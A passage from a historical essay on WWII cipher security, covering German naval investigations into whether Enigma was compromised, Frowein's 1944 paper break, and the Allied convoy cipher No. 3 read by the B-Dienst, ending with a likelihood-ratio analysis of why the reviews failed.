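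The Germans had a few hints about that too. An Allied prisoner in North Africa said that the British and Americans were running a very large joint "park" of punched-card machines, and nobody followed it up. (Meyer suspects the prisoner had mentioned Bletchley Park and the interrogator misunderstood.) Late in 1943 a German officer who had escaped in North Africa reported that the Americans had a large deciphering organisation with the same kind of equipment. The Germans tried to confirm his report but couldn't.

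### The loss of the Charlotte Schliemann and the Brake

The navy's most serious alarm came from the Indian Ocean. In February 1944 the Allies sank the Charlotte Schliemann, a supply ship for submarines there. The last submarine crew to see it, aboard U-532, waited a month for another supply ship, the Brake. On 12 March they watched the Allies sink that one before they had finished loading. Their commander radioed headquarters: "Presumably provisionings have been systematically compromised."

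That same morning the B-Dienst had warned that the enemy was interfering with a meeting between two other submarines 480 miles south of Cape Town. That evening one of them surfaced and found a large oil slick where the other should have been.

American codebreakers, who were reading the U-boat traffic partly to find out whether the Germans suspected anything, thought the location had affected the German reaction. They believed the Germans were ready to accept that Allied patrols were everywhere in the Atlantic, but would have found it harder to accept that two patrols had come across two supply ships by chance, a month apart, in so remote a sea.

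Headquarters reacted within 48 hours. On 14 March it sent special cipher settings, called "Maske", to a refuelling submarine and the three boats due to meet it. The settings used the names of crew members, whom the order identified only by service number. Headquarters cancelled the meeting place it had given four days earlier and assigned a new one in a message that only those four commanders could read. Two days later it used a similar procedure, "Schatten", for a meeting in the Indian Ocean. Within about four weeks it had sent eight sets of special settings and reached every U-boat at sea. It also used these settings to distribute a new keyword order, "Bellatrix alpha", for the whole fleet.

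These were sensible precautions against theft. A spy with the general key list, or a boarding party that had emptied a submarine's safe, would not normally know which sailor on another boat had a given service number. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* infers that the navy was worried about captured machines and settings, officers who talked when captured, and ordinary sailors who had seen officers' material. But as with Andromeda, a codebreaker could try to solve the message itself, and it made no difference whether the sender had taken the setting from a printed list or a crew roll.

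Maske also produced new evidence when the Allies sank two of the submarines in the refuelling party, U-801 and U-1059, near the new meeting place. If a stolen key list had caused the earlier losses, the new settings should have kept this meeting secret. The captured-key theory had therefore failed its first test, although the two losses could still have been bad luck, or the boats could have given themselves away by transmitting.

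The German navy made perhaps its best test of the cipher in the whole war with a third boat from that meeting, U-843. At the end of March the B-Dienst decrypted an American message that estimated where a German submarine would be at noon on the 30th. Headquarters asked the commander of U-843 for his actual position at that hour, and whether any enemy had seen him. His reply on 8 April showed that the American estimate was very accurate, yet as far as he knew, the only ships to have sighted him were one Spanish and one Portuguese, more than two weeks before.

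In fact the Americans had based their estimate on a decrypt of U-843's own position report of 24 March. They were alarmed to learn that the Germans had read the estimate. But the Germans could explain it without concluding that their cipher was broken, because Allied stations could also have taken bearings on U-843's transmission. Bearings, though, would have shown only where the boat was when it transmitted. The estimate was for more than five days later, so the Allies would also have had to guess the boat's course and speed correctly. There is no sign that headquarters pursued this problem.

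Meanwhile the navy conducted what the Americans called an exhaustive investigation into the two supply ships. The Americans learned the result from German naval attaché traffic dated 25 April 1944. The investigators had studied every German transmission in the area, the faint signals that radio receivers give off, and the known quality of Allied radar. They concluded that the Allies could have located the ships by direction-finding and analysis alone.

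Perhaps bearings and radar could have explained the losses, but so could codebreaking, and finding one sufficient explanation does not rule out the others. To test for codebreaking, the navy could have announced a false meeting by radio and kept every ship well away from it. An enemy relying on bearings and radar would have had nothing to detect there, so if the enemy had turned up, it had probably read the message.

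One later measure did hurt the codebreakers, although the Americans believed that it too came from a fear of capture. In the closing months of the war, the German navy gave individual U-boats their own ciphers so that the loss of one boat would not expose the rest. The Allies broke only two of these ciphers, in April 1945, and only because someone had also sent the same messages in the regular cipher. Each took as much work as breaking into a new month of normal traffic. Splitting traffic this way limits what an enemy can learn from any one key, however he gets it.

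### German studies of how to break Enigma

While the operational staff investigated treachery and radio direction-finding, German cryptanalysts kept studying whether an enemy could break Enigma, and in 1943 and 1944 their findings became less reassuring.

In May 1943 army researchers considered an attack that uses many messages sent at overlapping settings. According to *Information on the Enigma cipher machine found in the War Diary*, they put the chance of a suitable case below 1 percent unless the enemy had more than 100,000 letters in the same key. They also thought that sorting the messages would take too long on any equipment Germany had or was developing. They added that they were still examining how far this would change if the enemy had a substantial lead in deciphering machines. In July the armed forces high command told the army about another method, which the army judged possible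 in theory but hardly feasible in practice.

A year later, in May 1944, the army's analysts were more worried. They reviewed the navy's procedures and called its emergency key completely unsatisfactory. They thought an enemy could probably solve one of the navy's regular keys too, by exploiting a link with the call signs. They had also found a general way to recover an Enigma key from known plain text, using a large auxiliary machine. They believed four messages of about 250 letters each, sent at the same setting, could be enough to solve the army's own Enigma with a substantial system of such machines.

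The high command was less worried about the navy's Enigma. In a report of 25 August 1944, it accepted that an enemy with considerable machinery might solve the army's version, but thought that solving the navy's four-rotor version would take too much equipment and time.

The navy's own assessment is dated 10 July 1944. The Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), a US Army history based on captured documents and interrogations, attributes it to the naval high command's signal security section. The section said naval Enigma could conceivably be solved if the enemy made an "extraordinary mechanical outlay". It could imagine a suitable machine but had none and planned none, because the question did not seem to justify "such a difficult special constructional problem".

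The cost to Germany of building such a machine was the wrong thing to measure, because the British could justify spending far more than the German navy could. The British would use a machine to read the enemy's orders every day, while the Germans would only have used one to check their own security. By 1944 the British had been spending far more for four years.

The section was also judging its own work. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a study by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, shows that the section was responsible for the German navy's radio communications, its codes and ciphers, and their security. By late 1944 Stummel, one of the two naval officers who had asked the army about Wicher in 1942, was head of the whole communications service.

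### Frowein's solution

The best German answer came from inside that section. In 1944 the navy assigned a young officer, Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein, to study Enigma's security, and within a few months he had found a way to break it. The Army Security Agency reports that he needed a crib of only 25 letters, one more than in "Oberkommando der Wehrmacht", the name of the armed forces high command. (Meyer gives 50.)

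Frowein began with a hand method that tested one assumption after another, then worked out how to do the job on Hollerith punched-card machines. For the three-rotor army machine he needed a catalogue of 70,000 cards. The first sort would take 200 machine-hours, the second 8, and later ones less. The total was about 220 machine-hours per crib, so ten sorting machines could test one crib in a day.

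This was slow by British standards. A single bombe needed about six hours to run a crib through all the army's rotor orders, so it did the work of nearly forty sorters. But Frowein's method was a first attempt on paper, using machines that already existed, and it was fast enough to be dangerous. He also pointed out that the enemy could have prepared the cards at the start of the war and used them for as long as the three-rotor Enigma was in service. The army's reviewers had noticed much the same thing about the punched-card attack they considered in 1940.

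His result contradicted the July assessment by showing that an attacker could solve the army's Enigma without an extraordinary new machine. The fourth rotor would have made the naval version harder to solve, but *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States* credits Frowein with changing the minds of the navy's experts about that version too in late 1944.

The navy gave him the War Merit Cross. It also ordered changes to the rotors, but Meyer says they came too late, and the Army Security Agency judges them so ineffective that the navy might almost as well have done nothing. Cryptographers at the army and the high command also saw the results, and the Americans found no sign that these cryptographers were worried. The agency suggests that they may have thought cribs too hard to obtain, or been too busy designing better machines for later.

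One of those better designs was a rotor with notches that the user could change. In an ordinary Enigma, fixed notches determine when each rotor moves its neighbour, so a codebreaker testing a crib can predict the movement. The Army Security Agency thought the new rotor would probably have ended daily solutions of Enigma if the Germans had introduced it in 1943 as planned. According to Meyer, the factory was ready to produce it in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They approved it at conferences between November 1944 and January 1945 and ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended.

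They treated another improvement much the same way. The air force introduced a reflector that the user could rewire, and the Americans feared that they would get very few solutions if every service adopted it. The army found it too much trouble. Fricke, a cryptanalyst at the high command, said after the war that nobody had considered it important, "as the plugboard was the real safeguard".

Meyer argues that from 1943 the Germans behaved as if they knew about a large mechanised attack on Enigma. He cites their constant changes of procedure and their orders to keep important information off the radio. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* interprets much the same behaviour as fear that cipher material would be captured, and finds that confidence in the U-boat cipher itself stayed strong. The second interpretation fits the navy better. In March 1944 the navy took only two days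 to introduce new settings to guard against a stolen key, but the changeable rotor, which would have protected it against cryptanalysis, was not approved for nearly two years. As late as December 1944, headquarters was warning crews that enemy divers might recover cipher papers from boats sunk in shallow water.

### Denials after the war

The Army Security Agency's history claims that "not even a hint" of the Allied success reached the Germans through agents, prisoners or codebreaking. This is wrong, because the German naval war diary's entry for 10 August 1943 records an agent's report of that success. The history also contradicts itself one page later, where it mentions the prisoner who described the joint park of punched-card machines. The Germans lacked proof, or at least anything they accepted as proof.

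German officers went on defending Enigma for decades. When a Polish book claimed in 1967 that young Polish cryptologists had solved it, former officers dismissed the claim as "wishful thinking". Ratcliff notes that historians did not follow up the claim either.

Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the B-Dienst, answered the claim in his 1970 history of German radio intelligence. He accepted that the Allies had taken Enigma machines from captured submarines but insisted that they had not read the traffic regularly and could not have done so. He relied on the long Allied silence and on many conversations with Allied specialists, which he took as confirmation that the naval cipher had been secure. But the specialists who knew otherwise were still bound to secrecy, so they were very unlikely to have told him.

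Bonatz also argued that if the Allies had been reading Enigma, his own service, the B-Dienst, would have seen signs of it in the Allied signals it deciphered. This was a better argument, because the B-Dienst read a good deal of Allied traffic. But the Allies sent their Enigma intelligence in high-grade ciphers that Germany could not break, so Bonatz should not have expected to see it. In March 1944 some of it did slip into a message that the B-Dienst could read, the one that gave the position of U-843.

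## 1941–1943: The Allied convoy cipher that Germany was reading

The Allies made a similar mistake but eventually corrected it. Britain, the United States and Canada used a shared cipher, Naval Cipher No. 3, to run the Atlantic convoys, and the B-Dienst read it for most of 1942 and the first half of 1943. British codebreakers had evidence of this by August 1942, and American codebreakers grew suspicious in February 1943. The Allies replaced the cipher in June, while the German navy was still blaming radar for its losses.

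### How the cipher worked

No. 3 used two books instead of a machine. The clerk looked up each word in a codebook, wrote down its four-figure group, and then disguised the groups with a table of 15,000 key groups. *British cryptologic security failures in WWII* (2014) gives an example of this type of cipher in which "enemy frigate" becomes 2591 7482. The clerk picks a starting point in the table, where the key groups are 5668 8301, and subtracts the code groups from them, digit by digit and without borrowing, to get 3177 1929. The clerk also puts an indicator in the message so that the receiver knows where in the table to start.

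If two clerks start at the same place, an enemy can remove the key by subtracting one message from the other. With key group K and code groups A and B, (K − A) − (K − B) = B − A. An enemy who has the codebook, or has reconstructed most of it, can then look for two likely words whose groups differ by that amount. OP-20-G's *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* reports that with the codebook, the Germans could usually read part of the text from three overlapping messages, and sometimes from two.

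The more messages a table was used for, the more they overlapped. In August 1942 the general table for No. 3 was used for 218,000 groups. Even if the British had changed the table twice that month, each key group would have been used about seven times on average. The clerks made this worse by favouring starting places in the first few pages or near the top of a page. An analysis of British naval traffic in April 1942 confirmed the habit, which continued despite repeated warnings.

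In June 1941 the British had set No. 3 aside for joint use, but it carried little traffic until the United States entered the war that December. After that it was used for sailing reports, ocean routes, changes of route, meeting points for escorts and stragglers, and convoys' reports of their positions. These messages used special British-American call signs, so the Germans could easily pick them out from other traffic and often guess the address at the start.

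### What the B-Dienst read

After the war, British officers examined German signal logs and questioned the codebreakers. According to the Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945), the B-Dienst had made substantial progress by mid-February 1942, and at times that year it read as much as 80 percent of the traffic it intercepted. On 15 December 1942 the British began disguising the indicators, which set the Germans back until February 1943. After that, they sometimes knew a convoy's movements ten to twenty hours in advance.

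Nearly every day, they also read the signal in which the Admiralty told its ships where it thought the U-boats were, which let them predict how a convoy would try to avoid those U-boats. Some of the Admiralty's estimates probably came from Enigma. Joseph's *Revealed* describes how Commander Rodger Winn compiled the Admiralty's U-boat reports using intelligence from Bletchley Park. Bonatz was therefore right that the B-Dienst could have seen signs of the Enigma break in Allied signals. It probably did see some about a year before the U-843 message, though the Admiralty's estimates did not reveal their source either.

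Captured Italian intelligence officers told the Americans that the Germans had obtained copies of the codebook. The Admiralty, which had better evidence because it had the German records, concluded that the Germans had reconstructed it from the messages. Either way, a new codebook would have stopped the Germans from reading the messages for a while. OP-20-G estimates that they needed five to seven months to make good progress with a new codebook.

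### From ON 166 to the March convoys

The Americans first noticed signs of the leak in German orders to U-boats. In the winter of 1942–1943, OP-20-G's Atlantic Section, which read U-boat traffic, saw many messages telling a group of submarines to expect a convoy. These messages were weak evidence because the Germans could have predicted convoys from their regular sailing cycle, or learned of them from radio transmissions, agents, aircraft and prisoners. The expected convoy also often failed to appear.

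OP-20-G's *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* dates the first serious suspicion that the cipher was being read to the attack on convoy ON 166. On the night of 18 February 1943, two lines of submarines were waiting for an eastbound convoy. At 23:22 and 23:30, U-boat headquarters moved them to catch a westbound one. At 23:49 it formed a third group farther southeast, in case the convoy turned south. ON 166 was trying to get around the submarines to the south, and had received three route changes on 17 and 18 February, all in Naval Cipher No. 3. The third group found it on the morning of the 20th, and the convoy lost fifteen ships.

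On 26 February the Atlantic Section sent a memorandum about these moves to the headquarters of Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Fleet. The section's commanding officer also reported in person that it feared the cipher was compromised.

The events of mid-March looked even more suspicious. On 13 March, shore commanders ordered convoy HX 229 to turn due east at a point off Newfoundland instead of continuing northeast. Around midday on the 14th, U-boat headquarters was still positioning the Raubgraf group to meet a northeastbound convoy. At 18:47 it sent the group to a new area at high speed, and half an hour later it ordered the boats to catch an "eastbound convoy". Five of the boats had transmitted in between, but only to report their own positions or enemy aircraft.

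A leak did not explain so well why U-boat headquarters kept placing its patrol lines a few miles too far north, or why a submarine on its way to refuel found HX 229 only by accident on 16 March. OP-20-G suspected that the Germans had recovered only part of the order to turn east. The German logs later confirmed the leak. The Admiralty found that by 16 March the B-Dienst had read sixteen signals about HX 229 and a nearby convoy, SC 122, including HX 229's original route and an order diverting both convoys. The two convoys lost 22 ships.

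On 22 March the section read a German message that gave three points on the route of another convoy, TO 2, and its speed of 13 knots. The section told King's headquarters that the message was accurate, but could only check it against the headquarters' own estimates of the convoy's position, because nobody had given the section the convoy's dispatches. When it later got access to the files, it found a dispatch from Gibraltar that gave the same speed and three points, each within about ten nautical miles of the German ones.

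### The proof from HX 237

On 8 May the section's wall chart showed convoy HX 237 on a new route that would take it safely past the southern end of a long line of submarines. The section then temporarily lost the ability to read U-boat traffic. The next afternoon, Allied stations took bearings on short signals of the kind U-boats used to report a convoy, and the bearings placed the senders directly in HX 237's path. The submarines had evidently swept rapidly southeast.

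When the section could read the traffic again a few days later, it concentrated on three messages in the setting reserved for officers, which clerks enciphered twice. Its analysts guessed that the text contained the German for "an expected convoy" and tried grammatical variations of the phrase as cribs until one worked.

The first message gave the convoy's position late on 6 May. For several days the analysts could not work out where the Germans had got it. Then the submarine tracking room at King's headquarters helped them get access to the files of the headquarters' Convoy and Routing section. There they found a report that one of the escorts had sent in No. 3.

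| | Escort's report | German order |
|---|---|---|
| Time of position | 6 May, 21:30 GMT | 6 May, 23:30 German summer time (21:30 GMT) |
| Position | 43°56′N, 48°27′W | 43°57′N, 48°25′W |
| Course | 131° | not known precisely, apparently eastward |
| Speed | 9.5 knots | 9.3 knots |

The two positions are less than two nautical miles apart, and the German one is the centre of a grid square. The Germans could have got the time and a rough position by taking bearings on the escort's transmission, but one set of bearings would not have given them the speed. The missing course suggests they had recovered only part of the report.

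The second message, sent to the submarines, placed the convoy "further south and further ahead than assumed". Several Allied dispatches contained this information, so the section could not tell which one the Germans had read. The third message gave a position for 11 May within four nautical miles of a meeting point for stragglers at the same hour. This was another clear match, but shore commanders had sent the meeting point in a different British code, and the section could find no copy in No. 3.

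An order to expect a convoy was only somewhat more likely if the Germans were reading the cipher than if they were not. An order that repeated an escort's report almost exactly was far more likely if they were, but the analysts could recognise such an order only if they had the report. In three cases between February and April, the British eventually identified the dispatch that the Germans had read, but the Atlantic Section had none of the three dispatches at the time.

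OP-20-G gives this as one of three reasons for the American delay. The section had to fight even for daily estimates of convoy positions. The second reason was that the officers' messages, the only ones with identifiable leaks, were especially hard to break. The third was that British and American naval communications were so complicated that nobody seemed to know how often a message might be sent, or in which ciphers.

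With access to the files, the section reviewed its earlier suspicions. Including cases the British had identified, it found at least 39 presumed or confirmed compromises in U-boat traffic from January to June 1943. Sixteen dated from January to April, fifteen from May and eight from June. The Americans or the British had identified the source in 14 of them. These compromises were only a small part of what the B-Dienst read, since most decrypts never led to an order the Americans could recognise.

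The number rose in May partly because U-boat headquarters was becoming desperate and passing everything it could to its crews. The details became hard to explain unless Germany was reading the cipher. On 5 June, King's headquarters gave the patrol area of the American submarine Hake as 53°20′N, 37°00′W. OP-20-G's *Case of Presumed and Confirmed Compromise* compares this with a German order of 8 June that named the submarine and placed it at 53°21′N, 37°05′W.

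King's headquarters accepted the proof, and the British had meanwhile reached the same conclusion. In early June they proposed changing the key tables every week until a new codebook, No. 5, was ready. But the evidence kept growing, so the two navies introduced No. 5 on 10 June.

According to the Admiralty's records, it had already planned by April to introduce No. 5 for British traffic on 1 June. It later agreed with the US Navy that the same book should replace No. 3. The proof probably brought the change forward by a few weeks at most, although the American history makes the change look like a direct result of the proof.

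### Why the British took so long

The British had known much earlier. *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, a list by the Government Code and Cypher School, which ran Bletchley Park, includes six cases for No. 3. In the first, the contents of an 8 July message about American merchant ships appeared in enemy traffic on 29 July. Joseph dates the discovery to August 1942. The Admiralty had a division of ten people to protect its ciphers, but it depended on Bletchley Park for expertise, and Bletchley Park had assigned only two people to the task. One of them, Edward Travis, was the head of Bletchley Park and had little time for it.

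The Admiralty blamed the delay mainly on supply. No. 3 had been a spare edition of the British cipher, and there was no other to spare. Giving it to the Americans had already forced the Royal Navy to keep its own codebook longer than planned. The British tried to compensate by changing the general key table more often, every fifteen days from September 1942 and every ten days from February 1943, but they could not print and distribute tables fast enough to keep up with the traffic. In May 1943 they asked the US Navy to use standard British ciphers on its escorts as well, but it refused.

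By early 1942 the Government Code and Cypher School had designed a better system, with new key groups every day, and it passed trials that March. The navy started production immediately but did not begin using the system until July 1943.

So the British knew the cipher was weak and knew how to make a stronger one. Ralph Erskine, a historian of codebreaking whom Joseph quotes, accepts that logistics were a large part of the problem but also blames poor organisation and divided responsibility. A new codebook, he says, was "just a printing job" and cost almost nothing compared with a ship. In a review that went to only three officers, the Admiralty called the difficulties unavoidable but was frank about the results, describing No. 3 as "fatally insecure".

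### Doubts about the replacement

The U-boats mostly stayed away from the Atlantic convoys that summer, so the Allies could not tell whether No. 5 had solved the problem. In September the submarines returned. German headquarters first told one group to expect two westbound convoys, from the 21st and 23rd. On the 19th it told the group to expect one that day. U-boats attacked convoy ON 202 that night. Its escort had sent three reports in No. 5 on 16 and 17 September, and the Americans feared that the Germans had broken the new cipher too.

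The British were not convinced. They thought the Germans could have worked out the convoys' schedule from low-grade codes and patterns in the radio traffic. This was plausible, because most convoys had been using standard routes since July, and OP-20-G agreed that it had no definite proof.

In October a German order gave a position for convoy HX 261 that matched a message its escort had sent in No. 5, and this time the British agreed that the cipher was compromised. In November another German order gave three points on a route for stragglers from convoy SC 146, and two of them matched a dispatch in No. 5. OP-20-G found no further cases.

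The Admiralty, however, concluded from the German records that the B-Dienst never broke No. 5. The Americans may have identified a real leak but blamed the wrong cipher. The B-Dienst read the merchant ships' codes throughout the war. In October the escort was asking shore commanders to broadcast the position to merchant ships. In November the shore commanders had already broadcast the stragglers' route to them, and the Germans apparently did not know the convoy's own route. OP-20-G knew about the November broadcast but suspected No. 5 because of past experience. A match shows that information has leaked, but if the Allies sent it in two ciphers, it does not show which one the enemy was reading.

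### Allied attacks on Allied ciphers

Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, mentions that the Allies set up specialist teams to attack their own ciphers, monitor their own traffic for mistakes, and act on what they found.

The effects are easiest to see in the changes to Typex, a British cipher machine that the Royal Air Force had developed from the commercial Enigma. A review in late 1943 found that Typex was particularly vulnerable when messages began with stock phrases. From 29 December, clerks had to move the first ten to fifteen words to the middle of the text. From February 1944 they also pressed the letter-shift key at random, so that an enemy who guessed part of a message could no longer simply line up the guess with the cipher text.

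Some Typex machines had a plugboard, as Enigma did. The British tested theirs and found that it protected against only one method of attack. They also found that changing the settings monthly protected against that method as well as changing them daily, and in March 1945 they switched to monthly changes.

As far as the Admiralty could discover, the Germans never read Typex. But this is weak evidence of the machine's strength, because they hardly tried. They had captured several machines without the rotors, studied the problem briefly, and decided that their limited staff would achieve more on the codebooks.

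## Why the wartime reviews explained the evidence away

At the end of the war, the US Navy's codebreakers attributed the Germans' failure to "boundless blind and arrogant conceit". The phrase comes from *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), a handbook they kept extending until after the surrender. The handbook quotes captured German cryptanalysts who said they had progressed so far at an early stage that "further study was useless".

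The British made the same kind of mistake, so conceit doesn't explain much. Thimbleby describes how British bomber crews came to believe that a radio transmitter meant to identify them to their own side also protected them from the enemy. The crews who came home had used it, and nobody asked about the crews who didn't come home. Enigma decrypts later showed that the Germans were shooting bombers down because of those transmissions.

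The Allied convoy cipher is a more useful comparison. Several of the causes usually blamed for the German failure were present there too: a tiny security staff, divided responsibility, no spare codebook, and an innocent explanation for almost every suspicious German order. Yet the Allies replaced the cipher about ten months after British codebreakers first had evidence that it was compromised. These shared causes can explain why a review was slow, but they can't be the whole reason the Germans never accepted that the Allies had broken Enigma.

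### Who reviewed the ciphers, and who decided

Reviewers who run a system have a motive to clear it. The German navy's communications service, for example, investigated its own cipher in 1941 and was still vouching for it in July 1944. Fenner, at the high command, had a similar motive because he had helped develop the plugboard, and even in 1946 he would not accept the Polish success as a fact.

The army fits this explanation less well. Weierud and Zabell's *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (2019) reports that in the winter of 1939–1940 the army's reviewers belonged to the section that produced and distributed its ciphers, so they should have been inclined to find nothing. Instead, three newcomers, two of them from insurance companies, found the weakness in the doubled indicator within a few months and got the army to remove it. Frowein, who broke Enigma on paper in 1944, also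 worked for the office whose cipher he was attacking.

In 1942 the army gave its codebreaking agency the job of testing the army's ciphers. The agency did not issue the ciphers, and although its testers found many faults, they could not order any changes. Walter Fricke, an astronomer who worked there, told his interrogators that every request to change a system met "a storm of protest". The army's communications staff made the decisions, and the officer in charge usually knew nothing about cryptography. That year the analysts told the staff that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable. The staff replied that Germany had won all its battles with them so far, and that there was no need to burden the troops with new methods.

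Winning battles is poor evidence that a cipher is secure, because an enemy can read an order and still lack the troops to act on it. Bletchley Park was reading the German air force's general Enigma key for much of 1940, including while Germany was conquering France.

So who could overrule the analysts mattered more than who employed them. The American section that argued the convoy cipher was insecure had not designed it, and could take its evidence directly to the headquarters of the US Fleet, whose ships were at risk.

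### Six agencies

Germany had six major cryptologic agencies, one each for the armed forces high command, the army, the navy, the air force, the Foreign Office and the Nazi leadership. Weierud and Zabell find little cooperation among them, except that the high command's agency had contacts with those of the army and the Foreign Office.

The doubled indicator shows the harm this did. The army abolished it in the first half of 1940. The air force still used it for one key throughout the Norwegian campaign, which ended that June. The navy had dropped it from its main cipher in 1937 but kept it on some minor circuits. According to *German Naval Ciphers*, Berlin and the naval attaché in Tokyo enciphered their message settings twice until 10 January 1945.

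Poor sharing also split up the evidence. The army had the Polish decrypts, the navy had the disturbed meetings and the agent's report from Washington, and the high command's analysts knew about the prisoner who had described a large Allied park of punched-card machines. Weak signs like these amount to strong evidence only if somebody has them all. Five independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 1,024, but if five offices had one observation each, each office would have a ratio of only 4 and could reasonably attribute its observation to something else.

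Sharing would probably not have been enough, though. Navy representatives attended some of the interrogations about the Polish decrypts in 1943, yet the navy went on blaming captured keys. The Americans who suspected the convoy cipher also had to fight their own headquarters for the dispatches they needed, but once they had them, they could compare an escort's report with a German order almost line by line. The Germans rarely got such direct evidence, because the Allies sent most of their Enigma intelligence in ciphers that Germany could not read. The clearest exception was the American estimate of U-843's position in March 1944, and the German navy could still attribute that to direction-finding. Part of the Allies' success therefore came from better evidence rather than better reviewers.

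### Studies without messages

The Germans could have produced better evidence by attacking their own traffic. The Army Security Agency found that German security studies of Enigma were purely theoretical. The analysts never obtained actual traffic for them and never made the expensive practical effort that a real solution required. As a result, the agency argued, they did not know how reliably a determined enemy could find cribs, or what engineers could build if asked.

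Fricke said the analysts had always wanted to work on German messages as they did on foreign ones, but never got the chance. They often thought that the Russian systems they were solving would have been secure if Russian clerks had used them properly, and that the cryptographers in Moscow would be very unhappy to see what the clerks actually did.

Germany also had talented people. Weierud and Zabell count three future presidents of the German Mathematical Society among its wartime cryptologists. But it did not always assign its talent well. The high command had the army Enigma examined by Gisbert Hasenjaeger, a wounded soldier who later became a distinguished logician but had not yet been to university. He admitted missing one of the machine's major weaknesses. An air force cryptanalyst complained that mathematicians mostly used their training "to calculate, on the basis of well-known formulae,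 how many possibilities" a system allowed, while other people broke it. He was prejudiced against mathematicians, but many people did defend Enigma by citing the number of possibilities.

The army had an estimate of how much traffic was safe. The Army Security Agency reports that investigations by Pietsch, one of the original reviewers, put the limit at 20,000 letters a day. The figure may not be exact, because the agency cites TICOM's *Report on information obtained from PW CS/2318 Obstlt Mettig*, and Mettig was weak on technical matters. The estimate's only stated condition was that clerks used the machine properly. Fricke believed that if they also kept to the maximum message length, "everything would be all right".

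The agency gives no derivation for the number, but its size suggests one. With a given daily key, the three rotors have 17,576 positions. If clerks chose their starting positions at random, 20,000 letters would use each position about 1.1 times on average. German studies assumed that an attacker needed around thirty messages overlapping at the same setting, and reaching that average would take more than 500,000 letters a day. Against that attack, 20,000 letters looks very safe unless clerks choose predictable positions such as HIT and LER.

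But the bombe needed only a crib in one message, not overlapping messages, and a 25-letter crib is an eight-hundredth of the daily allowance. Limiting volume might leave the enemy fewer cribs to choose from, but a weather report that opened with the same words every morning would still supply one. Ratcliff reports that in March 1944 Bletchley Park solved the keys for 30 percent of the army traffic it worked on.

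The history of the T52, another German machine, which enciphered teleprinter messages, suggests that an actual break could prompt a redesign. In 1939 Erich Hüttenhain, the high command's leading cryptanalyst, found that he could solve it from a hundred letters without a crib, although the army considered it secure. It went into use anyway. From 1940 the Swedes tapped lines that carried its traffic, and read it for several years. Then in 1942 Heinrich Döring, an army cryptanalyst, showed that messages sent on the same key made the T52 easy to break, and found that its successor wasn't much better. The Germans designed a new model, and after he broke that in 1943, they designed another.

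Buggisch, who worked under Döring, said that the army only began to check all new devices mathematically after Döring took his results to its chief signal officer. Even then it was hard to get anyone to act. Still, the army had the same bureaucracy and was fighting the same war when it redesigned the T52 as when it left Enigma alone. One difference was that the people responsible for the T52 had a colleague who kept breaking it.

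### The cost of replacement

Replacing Enigma would have been a huge job. The Germans issued newly wired rotors at the start of the war and kept the same wirings to the end. Changing the rotors after every suspected capture would have been impractical because so many machines were in use. The designers therefore relied on the machine staying secure even if the enemy had the rotors.

Cost also weakened the changes the Germans did make. When the navy added the fourth rotor in 1942, some stations still had three-rotor machines, so it wired the new parts to imitate the old reflector at one setting. *German Naval Ciphers* says this let Allied cryptanalysts work out the new wiring before anyone had captured the parts.

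The British also had shortages. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Dermot Turing's *The Enigma Traitors*, they became worried about the Typex machines their army was using in North Africa and decided to upgrade them at once. They then discovered that codebreakers at Bletchley Park were using dozens of the scarce improved machines for their own work.

But cost can't explain why the Germans didn't make cheap improvements. The navy could have cut extra notches in the rings of its rotors on board ship to make them turn less predictably. It could have replaced each double-ended plugboard cable with two simpler wires, so that A could become F without F becoming A. Every naval key also used exactly ten cables, so the codebreakers could reject any tentative solution that didn't leave six letters unswapped. The navy could have told clerks to use nine cables one day and eleven the next, which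 needed only a few spare cables.

The Germans put a great deal of effort into other changes in the same years, including new keyword procedures, special settings for individual boats and tons of printed cipher material. They were willing to work for security, but they hadn't tried to break the machine, so they didn't know which changes would help most.

### Radar, patrols and 48 meetings at sea

Ratcliff concludes in *Search for Security* that the navy's investigators used flawed methods and, above all, credited the Allies with superior radar and location technology. Like the theory of captured keys, these explanations were partly true. According to an unsigned naval report of 1944, directions from the direction-finding service had given aircraft radar "remarkable and decisive assistance". This was a sensible attempt to explain how a short-range device could find submarines in an ocean. At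 his Nuremberg trial, Dönitz still blamed aircraft and radar for the jump in losses.

Allied cover stories encouraged such explanations. According to Meyer, they worked fairly well for attacks on Rommel's supply ships, but the Allies did not always use them when attacking U-boat meetings. Cover stories can therefore explain why the Germans missed some of the evidence, but not why they blamed stolen keys for the attacks they noticed that had no visible cover.

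Counting helps when several explanations are partly true. After the supply ship Brake sank in March 1944, the American section that read U-boat traffic tried to see the problem as the German navy might. It reviewed the messages since September 1943 and found that U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of their 48 major rendezvous. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* calls this pattern too irregular to support strong conclusions, especially since the Germans already believed that Allied patrols were everywhere.

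Whether that is right depends on how many meetings ordinary patrols would have disturbed. Suppose that an enemy who was reading the positions would appear at 44 percent of meetings. He would miss the rest because some decrypts came too late or because he had no ships or aircraft nearby. Suppose also that patrols alone would disturb 20 percent, and that the meetings were independent of one another. With 21 disturbed meetings and 27 undisturbed ones, the likelihood ratio is

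(0.44 / 0.20)²¹ × (0.56 / 0.80)²⁷ ≈ 1,000.

This is strong evidence of a break, because patrols alone should have disturbed only about ten meetings. But if patrols would have disturbed 40 percent, or about nineteen meetings, the ratio is

(0.44 / 0.40)²¹ × (0.56 / 0.60)²⁷ ≈ 1.15,

which is hardly evidence at all.

These rates are only illustrative. The 44 percent is 21 divided by 48, and no other rate would make a break look more likely. Expecting a codebreaking enemy to turn up at 70 percent of meetings would give a ratio of about 0.84 in the first case, which is very slightly reassuring, and about 0.001 in the second. The meetings were also not really independent, since one group of Allied ships could disturb several in the same waters. If they came in pairs that always had the same outcome, the ratio of 1,000 would drop to about 32. The count also depends on boats that survived to report,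 which is the problem the bomber crews overlooked.

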